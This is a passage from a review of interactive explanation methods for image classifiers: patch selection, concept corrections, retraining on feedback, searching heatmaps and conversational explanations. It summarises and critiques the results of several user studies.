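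| Model's original answer | Correct decisions, static | Correct decisions, interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |
| All photos | 72.68% | 73.57% |

The overall difference of 0.89 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.749). With either version, participants believed about 40% of the wrong answers. The study can't rule out a modest effect, though, since the spread of the scores means the true difference could plausibly lie between 5 points worse and 6.5 points better. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the 70 sets of decisions as if 70 different people had made them.

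Nguyen and colleagues also broke down the interactive results by what happened to the model's answer:

| Original answer | After the user's selections | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed, but never to the right species | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Became right | 65.43% |

When a wrong answer stayed the same, participants accepted it almost half the time. An answer that holds up under several tests understandably seems more reliable, but these tests are not independent. Suppose none of the 50 candidate photos shows a cardinal. The user selects the head, then the beak, then the tail, and gets "summer tanager" each time. This looks like three confirmations, although no selection could have produced "cardinal". The table doesn't prove that repetition misled people, since the wrong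 answers that survived may have been the most convincing ones from the start.

A changed answer is not a reliable sign that the first one was wrong, either. The averages imply that users' selections changed about a quarter of the right answers and between half and three quarters of the wrong ones. At those rates, someone who rejected the model's first answer only when it changed would have been right 64 to 73% of the time, at best about as often as people with static explanations.

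The rule would work even worse in an app whose answers are usually right. Suppose a classifier identifies 90 of 100 birds correctly. At the same rates, users' selections would change about 23 of the right answers and 5 to 7 of the wrong ones, so roughly four out of five changes would replace a right answer.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why interactivity didn't help. First, the birds in CUB are mostly centred and clearly visible, so the classifier usually uses the right part of the image already. They expect interactivity to help more in cluttered scenes. Second, CHM-Corr gets some photos wrong whatever the user selects. For a photo of a chipping sparrow, a user's selections changed the model's answer from Baird's sparrow to three other wrong species.

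Both reasons are plausible, but they don't explain why participants still accepted the original wrong answer about a third of the time when the classifier did arrive at the right species. They could see that the answer had changed, but not which of the two was correct. Someone who knows birds might have done better, but the study recruited people for their knowledge of machine learning.

### Correcting a concept

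Concept bottleneck models allow a more direct kind of correction, because they calculate the label from predicted concepts. If the model has missed a cardinal's crest, the user can set "red crest" to 1 and the model recalculates the scores. In a linear model, the score for a species *c* changes by

$$\Delta S_c = w_{c,k}\,(z_k-\hat z_k)$$

Here *w* is the weight of concept *k* for that species, *z* with a hat is the model's prediction, and *z* is the user's value. The following weights and predictions are invented:

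| Concept | Prediction | Weight for cardinal | Weight for summer tanager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Red crest | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Black mask | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The cardinal scores 1.4 and the tanager 1.6, so the model answers "summer tanager". Setting the crest to 1 adds 1.8 to the cardinal's score and takes 0.9 from the tanager's. The scores are now 3.2 and 0.7, so the model answers "cardinal".

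When users select patches, the classifier still has to recognise what the patches contain, whereas users who correct a concept supply that information themselves, and the model doesn't process the photo again. Correcting a concept can help when the model used the patch showing a crest but failed to detect the crest. It takes more knowledge, though, since a beginner can select a bird's head without knowing what a supercilium is. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) also distinguishes correcting a concept from editing the photo until the model detects it, which may take several attempts.

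*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested corrections on bird photos and knee x-rays. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in grading arthritis from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Accuracy on the bird photos also improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of concepts (all the wing colours, for example, form one group).

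The corrections came from the datasets' labels, not from people. For CUB, the team had also given every bird of a species the same concepts, so if most crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having them. The corrections therefore contained information about the species as well as the individual bird. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results optimistic, as does the assumption that experts never misidentify a concept.

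Most recent studies also simulate the corrections. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), simulated corrections raised accuracy on CUB from 76.46% to 83.16%. They fixed 60.67% of the errors but also changed 9.92% of the answers that had been right. Shuffling which correction went to which concept reduced accuracy to 53.54%, so the gain depended on the concepts' meanings.

*NeRD* (2026) describes a test on skin images as clinician intervention, but the corrections again came from the dataset. The researchers corrected only cases that the model had diagnosed wrongly, so no right diagnosis could become wrong. Accuracy rose from 80.76% to 85.82%. A real clinician doesn't know in advance which diagnoses are wrong, and might change some right ones to wrong ones.

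### When a true correction makes the answer worse

Users will rarely check every concept, and correcting only some of them can do harm. Suppose another cardinal sits in the shade, and the model from the example predicts only 0.2 for "red body", with the other predictions unchanged. A user sees that the body is red and corrects it:

| Corrections | Cardinal | Summer tanager | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
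| None | 0.7 | 0.2 | Cardinal |
| Red body | 1.5 | 1.8 | Summer tanager |
| Red body and red crest | 3.3 | 0.9 | Cardinal |

The first correction is accurate, but it makes the answer wrong. The model had underestimated both the red body and the crest, and the two mistakes had partly cancelled out.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often correcting only some concepts makes a model worse on CUB. They corrected 50 concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Although their models had extra training to perform well once all the concepts were correct, in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse on average than with no corrections.

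That percentage overstates the problem because it counts even tiny increases in the model's average loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the right answers. The largest increase averaged only 0.0054. Penalising harmful steps during training reduced that average to 0.0004 and the share of affected orders to 51.4%.

The order of corrections also matters. In *TRACE* (2026), correcting the most influential concepts first quickly improved the performance of a model for assessing brain tumours. Correcting more than two concepts in random order gave worse results than correcting none, because related measurements became inconsistent. An interface could therefore present influential concepts first and update related ones together. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead starts with the concepts the model is least certain about, to save experts'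 time.

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Lower Harm Misleads* that low harm from corrections does not necessarily make a model better, because harm also falls if the model barely responds to corrections or if its uncorrected answers are so poor that there is little left to damage. On breast ultrasound images, one training method reduced the harm from corrections but reduced their benefit even more in all 21 comparisons. On CUB, the penalty proposed by Verghese and colleagues reduced harm for all 80 sets of concepts but made predictions slightly worse for all 80, and most of that loss was present before any correction. Developers should therefore measure both how much corrections help and how much they harm, and compare the final answers.

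### What happened when people made the corrections

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave people sliders for correcting concepts. In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten skin images. In another, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model that recognised the cards.

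Seven of the 12 dermatology participants used the sliders. They diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't use them. In the blackjack study, 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them, and their choice of moves again didn't improve significantly. Across both studies, only 43 of 336 slider changes altered a model's answer. The corrections often made the concepts more accurate, but the models' answers mostly didn't improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and the models gave weight to different concepts.

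The blackjack results hint that corrections may be more useful when the model is less accurate. Furby and colleagues made one of the two models less accurate by training it on cards with a different design. Among people who had this model and sliders but no heatmaps, those who used the sliders chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't. With the accurate model, slider users did slightly worse than non-users (83.8% and 86.6%). This pattern makes sense because a less accurate model gives people more mistakes to correct. But each group had only about 13 people, and they decided whether to use the sliders, so those who did may have been more careful players.

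Slider users in the blackjack study also agreed with the model more often, which Furby and colleagues interpret as greater trust and sometimes over-trust. Part of this increase arose because the study counted a decision as agreement if it matched any answer the model had given, and people who used the sliders could see several. Agreement with a single answer rose less, from 76.7% for the model's first answer to 83.3% for its last.

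In the same study, people who saw the concepts without sliders made better decisions than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.042). At least for blackjack, there is stronger evidence for showing people the concepts than for letting people change them.

### Using corrections to retrain the model

If a classifier relies on branches to recognise cardinals, correcting it on one photo doesn't prevent the same mistake on the next, so users would have to correct it repeatedly. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train models on users' corrections. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work. An early example, EluciDebug, sorted emails, showed users which words it used, and let them raise or lower each word's importance. It helped them understand the system and adapt it to their needs more quickly.

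Pixels are harder to adjust than words, so image tools usually ask users to mark areas that shouldn't matter. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) compares two ways of using such marks. CAIPI adds altered copies of a photo to the training set. If the user marks the branch as irrelevant, the copies can show the same cardinal with different backgrounds. RRR ("right for the right reasons") penalizes the model during training when its heatmap highlights the wrong area. The experiment used existing outlines of the relevant areas instead of marks from users.

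Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, let users mark whole concepts as irrelevant, such as "beach" in a bird classifier. Deleting the concept isn't enough, because other concepts may carry the same information, and the model may have learned too little about the birds themselves. Their program, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model so that unusual combinations count for more. It estimates the probability *p* that a photo's combination of label and background came from a version of the data with shuffled labels, and gives the photo the weight

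$$u=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Photos of waterbirds on grass are rare in the real data but more common after shuffling. If *p* is 0.8 for one of these photos, it gets a weight of 4. A photo of a waterbird on a beach, with a *p* of 0.4, gets a weight of 0.67. CBDebug also alters some of the photos to weaken the link further. It improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of photos by up to 26%. But it removes a marked concept for every class, which is a problem if the concept misleads the model about one species and is useful for another.

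Tests with people are scarce here too. In *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025), 12 participants corrected the outlines of objects in 20 images each. Participants whose tool also applied their corrections to similar cases reported less repetitive work. Outlining objects differs from judging a label, and reports of less work don't show that the corrections were right.

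Teso and colleagues list design principles for such tools, including making changes easy to undo, always acting on feedback, and showing its effect. For a bird app with many users, acting on all feedback could make the model less accurate, since a beginner may wrongly mark the crest as irrelevant. The app could immediately apply a correction to that user's photo but have an expert check it before it changes the shared model.

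### When redirecting can help

Whether redirecting can work depends on why the model was wrong:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Choosing other patches | Correcting a concept |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier used the branch instead of the bird | Can help | Can help if the branch led to a wrong concept |
| It used the head but didn't detect the crest | Unlikely to help | Can help |
| The right species isn't among the candidate photos | Can't help | Not a problem if the model scores every species |
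| No concept on the list separates the two species | Can help if a visible part does | Can't help |
| The photo doesn't show the part that differs | Can't help | Can help if the user saw that part of the bird |

Users can correct even a fixable mistake only if they suspect that something is wrong, make a suitable change, and recognise the new answer as better. Birdwatchers who can do all three may not need the app to identify that bird. Redirecting the model probably helps most when users can see a feature clearly but don't know which species has it.

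A developer can estimate the largest possible benefit before recruiting users. For CUB, a program can use the marked part locations to select the patches over each bird's head, wings and tail, then count how many wrong answers become right and how many right ones become wrong. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of photos and the best selection fixes 15% of those mistakes, even perfect users could correct only 1.5 answers in every 100. The developer would then do better to improve the classifier first.

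## Searching through many explanations and asking questions about them

A developer who wants to improve a classifier needs to know which faults recur. A highlighted branch in one cardinal photo may be a fluke, but if the classifier relies on branches in 100 of 5,000 photos, its training data probably need to be improved. To find this out, the developer has to compare hundreds of explanations, which controls on a single photo's explanation don't allow.

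### Why reading explanations one by one fails

Reading 5,000 heatmaps at ten seconds each would take nearly 14 hours, so people look at a sample. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they judge explanations and other text that models write. One said their team usually sampled examples, "which is not very satisfactory".

A sample can easily miss the pattern. If the fault affects 2% of photos, someone who reads 20 random heatmaps has a 67% chance of seeing no cases. Reading 100 lowers this to 13%, but one case is not enough to recognize a pattern. The chance of seeing at least three is only 32%. Picking photos by hand is no better if people pick the ones that fit what they already suspect.

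Search tools replace random reading with a few basic operations:

| Operation | Example for a bird classifier |
|---|---|
| Sort | Put the photos with the least highlighting on the bird first |
| Group | Collect all the summer tanagers that the classifier called cardinals |
| Filter | Show only wrong answers with a confidence above 0.9 |
| Link views | Click a bar in a chart to see the photos it counts |
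| Answer questions | Ask how often branches appear in the highlighted areas |

Sorting and filtering explanations requires a number for each one. Concept lists already have scores, but a heatmap has no single value that measures how unusual the highlighted area is.

### Sorting heatmaps by where the highlighting falls

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, get such numbers by comparing the heatmap with an area that a person has marked as the subject of the photo. They first reduce the heatmap to a set of important pixels, *S*. With *G* for the pixels in the marked area, they calculate three scores:

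$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G\cup S|}\qquad \text{GTC}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G|}\qquad \text{SC}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|S|}$$

IoU (intersection over union) measures how closely the two areas match. GTC (ground truth coverage) is the share of the bird that the heatmap highlights, and SC (saliency coverage) is the share of the highlighting that falls on the bird. Suppose a cardinal covers 20 squares of a grid, and the heatmap highlights 10 squares, 8 of them on the bird. GTC is 8/20 = 0.4, and SC is 8/10 = 0.8. IoU is 8/22 ≈ 0.36, because the bird and the highlighting together cover 22 squares.

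Combining these scores with whether the model was right gives eight groups, which Boggust and colleagues named as follows:

| Where the highlighting falls | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closely matches the object | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Only on part of the object | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| On the object and its surroundings | Context dependent | Context confusion |
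| Mostly elsewhere | Sufficient context | Distractor |

A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on branches could start with the "sufficient context" group. In one ImageNet example there, the model correctly recognised a snowmobile, but the heatmap highlighted a helmet. Someone who reviewed only the model's mistakes would miss photos like this.

The team spent 30 minutes trying the tool with a dermatologist on a skin cancer classifier. Many photos in the "sufficient context" group contained artefacts that occurred only in the dataset's benign images, and the classifier had apparently learned to use them. The dermatologist could tolerate a few such cases but, after seeing so many, said, "I would discard the model." Heatmaps that extended onto the skin around a lesion were less worrying, because cancerous cells can lie beyond its visible border. Low overlap is therefore a reason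 to look at a photo, but an expert still has to decide whether anything is wrong.

In another session, a researcher returned to beer reviews they had previously studied by skimming an unsorted file. With the reviews grouped, they found incomplete or wrong annotations they had never noticed. Both sessions are demonstrations, since nobody did the same task without the tool.

The scores also depend on how people marked the subject. For ImageNet, the team used rectangular boxes, so highlighted leaves inside a bird's box would count as part of the bird. Outlines avoid this problem, but overlap still measures only location, so a classifier that relies on colour alone could be categorised as "human aligned" every time.

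Users can also query the tool by painting over part of a photo, and it lists the classes whose heatmaps best match that area. When the team painted over a person's hat in a photo of a dog, the top classes were sombrero, cowboy hat and bonnet. A developer could paint over a crest to see which species the classifier associates with that part of the photo. Painting a query doesn't require existing annotations.

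### Looking for planted faults in a bird classifier

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave practitioners a classifier with known faults. They trained it on ten bird species and chose the photos so that it would learn to rely on unreliable features. For example, every training photo of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training photo did. The classifier also learned to recognise pine grosbeaks by the red of the males, so it had trouble recognising the yellow females.

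The 18 participants all had experience with machine learning, though six had built at most one image model. Each spent about an hour with an interface that linked several kinds of explanation. They could click on a cell in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier labels one species as another, to see the photos counted in that cell. The photos came with heatmaps and a ranked list of concepts such as "cactus", which the team had collected by asking crowd workers to describe the highlighted areas. Participants could filter this list, search for a concept, and look up the features an expert would use for each species.

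About two thirds of the participants identified faults. The average score was 3.5, with one point for a fault and a suitable fix and half a point for a fault alone. Participants generally needed more than one kind of explanation. Concept lists let them find frequent faults without opening every photo, while the photos and heatmaps were better for finding rare ones. For instance, the classifier had misclassified one American goldfinch as a pine grosbeak, and participants saw that the photo's brightness, which wasn't in the concept lists, made the bird look reddish.

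Participants rarely looked for faults behind correct answers unless the researchers nudged them. For example, the classifier recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, which caused no visible errors because it also worked in the test photos. One participant decided after a few images that the classifier relied too much on colour for most species, then looked for confirmation instead of other faults. Some participants felt overwhelmed by the number of functions at first, and only half used the search. Those with little experience of image models often didn't know where to start, so a tool for them should suggest a sequence of steps.

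The success rate doesn't show how much the interface helped, because nobody searched for the same faults with heatmaps alone. The researchers also discussed four specific failures with the participants, who might not have found all of them unaided. The concept names describe what crowd workers saw in the highlighted areas, which may not be what the classifier used. Only four participants questioned how faithful the concept lists were.

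### The same information with and without interaction

Hossain and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. Their tool, ExCritique, is for reviewing explanations by vision-language models, which answer questions about images and can explain their answers in words. A program gives each explanation three scores between 0 and 1. The table's last column shows the scores for an explanation about a cow and a sheep.

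| Score | How the program calculates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Fidelity | Turns claims about the image into yes-or-no questions, has a model answer them from the image, and takes the share answered "yes" | 0.333 |
| Contrastiveness | Hides the answer options in the explanation, estimates how strongly the rest supports each option, and divides the support for the model's answer by the total | 0.479 |
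| Concept Attribution | Lists the visible concepts that are relevant to the question and takes the share that the explanation mentions | 1.000 |

The model answered that the relationship between the two animals was symbiotic, but the correct answer was competitive. Its explanation also discussed competition, so the estimated support was 0.915 for "symbiotic" and 0.995 for "competitive". Dividing 0.915 by the sum of the two gives 0.479. Concept Attribution was perfect simply because the explanation mentioned both animals.

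None of the three scores measures faithfulness. The model writes its explanation after choosing an answer, and the program compares the text with the image and the answer options, not with the calculation that produced the answer.

ExCritique displays the distribution of each score and a map that places similar examples close together. When a user selects a range of scores, the map shows only the matching examples, and clicking on one opens the image, the explanation and the evidence for each score. The comparison interface was a spreadsheet with the same types of information, including the score distributions and the evidence. Users could sort it but not filter it. The two interfaces therefore had essentially the same content and differed only in how users interacted with it, whereas the overlays for bird photos also added part names.

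Sixteen people with machine learning experience, mostly PhD students, used each interface for ten minutes with a different set of images. Their task was to find as many faulty explanations or questionable scores as possible.

| Average per person | ExCritique | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Examples opened | 6.25 | 5.56 |
| Examples flagged as problems | 2.44 | 1.69 |
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 69.7 | 72.5 |
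| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 27.0 | 27.8 |

Participants flagged 0.75 more examples with ExCritique (p = 0.04), though the plausible range is 0.04 to 1.47. The difference in examples opened could easily be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the filters helped people find interesting cases faster, leaving more time to study them. One participant needed two clicks to find explanations with high Contrastiveness and low Concept Attribution, a search that had required tedious scrolling in the spreadsheet.

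This is good evidence that interaction can change what people find, but the team didn't check whether the flagged examples were real problems. The instructions encouraged participants to look for disagreements between the scores, which are easy to find with filters and may have a harmless cause. Planting faults, as Balayn and colleagues did, would show whether the extra flags were correct. The result also concerns searching a collection, and when people judged a single bird photo, the interactive patches of CHM-Corr++ didn't measurably help.

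The same controls should work for heatmaps, since filters need only a score for each image, and the overlap scores from *Shared Interest* would work for this. The benefit could be larger or smaller, because people can skim a page of heatmaps much faster than a page of written explanations.

### Asking questions in a chat

Filters are of little use to people who don't know what to filter for. With a chat assistant, users can ask a question in their own words, and a language model selects a suitable calculation.

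*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared such an assistant with a dashboard of charts and sliders. Both explained the same heart disease classifier with the same methods, so the content was again nearly equal. The data were tabular, with 13 values for each patient, such as age and cholesterol. The researchers recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five from the analysis for suspected misuse of AI or similar problems.

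With the chat assistant, four of the five participants correctly named the factor that contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the dashboard, all five named the top factor for the model as a whole, which appeared in a neighbouring chart. Participants also rated the chat higher for ease of use, clarity and understanding, by a median of two points out of five, but not for trust. All three interviewees wanted a tool that combined the two. Five participants are too few for firm conclusions, but any dashboard is worth checking for the same mix-up between charts.

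One participant thought that the chat's language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had made the medical prediction. The language model only chose which calculation to run. It never received the result, which the program displayed in a fixed template. This design prevents the language model from misreporting a result, but it can still choose the wrong calculation. In a separate test with 343 requests, the language model responded correctly to 87%.

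A larger study shows a more serious risk. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people judge loan applications, first alone and then with predictions from an AI that was right 70% of the time. These are the results for three of the five groups, each with 61 people:

| | Prediction only | With dashboard | With language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 63% |
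| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Average time for the study | 22 min | 34 min | 62 min |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who used the chat were significantly more likely than dashboard users to abandon a right answer. They were also worse at identifying the factors that mattered most to the model. He and colleagues suspect that fluent answers made the explanations seem more plausible and led people to overestimate the AI. Two simpler chats with prepared questions came close to the dashboard, at 23% and 26% in the second row, so the language model may have been more of a problem than the chat format.

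These loan data were also tabular, so every factor already had a name and a value. With medical tables, a user can likewise ask about a patient's cholesterol and get an answer based on one number. A chat system for images first has to bridge the semantic-pixel gap. To determine whether a cardinal's crest mattered, a program would have to find the crest and test its effect on the classifier. Otherwise, the language model may describe the photo instead of explaining the classification.

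Studies of chats about image explanations have so far tested an easier task, learning to read heatmaps. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), 120 people saw five photos that three classifiers had labelled identically, and tried to pick the most accurate classifier by comparing the classifiers' heatmaps. Half then discussed another photo's heatmap with a human expert they believed was an AI system, while the others read about it for 15 minutes. Everyone then repeated the task. The heatmaps came from either Grad-CAM or LIME, which hides segments of a photo in many combinations and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs.

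| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% |
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% |

Conversation clearly helped. But the team had selected photos where the better classifiers had more sensible heatmaps, so participants could succeed by learning to prefer maps that covered several parts of the animal and little background. Outside the experiment, a poor classifier can also produce a sensible-looking map. Many of participants' questions were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or how the method creates a heatmap. A short page of common questions and answers might provide some of the same benefit.

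*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, replaced the expert with a real chatbot called EMCEE, a vision-language model that the team trained further on conversations it had generated itself. Among 60 people, those who talked to EMCEE improved more than those who used the original model or only read. However, the participants were split across four heatmap methods and three groups, with only five people in each combination. To remove false statements from the training conversations, the team used a detector that was right about 79.5% of test sentences, so some errors probably remained. Beginners ask about a heatmap because they don't understand it, so they are unlikely to notice when a chatbot misdescribes it.

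### Following written reasoning step by step

Written explanations can also be interactive without a chat if people can move through the reasoning at their own pace. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this with solutions to school maths problems. They analysed the results of 125 students, who each judged ten solutions in one of four formats. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, and students who called a solution wrong had to identify the faulty step.

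| Format | Judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. No two formats differed significantly in time.

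Overall accuracy is a weak measure here, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. A format could therefore raise the score just by making people more suspicious, and one correct solution per person is too few to measure false alarms well. Identifying the wrong step by luck is much harder, so the gain of 13 to 19 percentage points on that task is more convincing.

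Unlike the ExCritique comparison, this study changed the presentation and the controls together, so it can't show how much of this gain came from interaction. The interactive formats also had a summary of the problem, matching colours for each quantity, and a layout that kept the question in view, all of which a static page could offer.

The matching colours are probably the easiest feature to reuse for image explanations. A concept list could print "red crest" in the same colour as an outline around the crest, so users can find the crest without hovering. Showing one step at a time would suit a concept bottleneck model, but a heatmap has no steps.

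The improvement in finding errors is less likely to carry over to birds. A student can check a multiplication using only what is on the page, but a user needs the photo and some knowledge of birds to check that a bird has a black mask, and access to the classifier to check that the mask raised the cardinal score by 1.6. The label can also be wrong even when every listed concept is true of the bird, because another species fits better. A team that adapts this test to birds should therefore include wrong labels as well as wrong concepts, use as many right answers as wrong ones, and give one group a static page with the same colours and summary.
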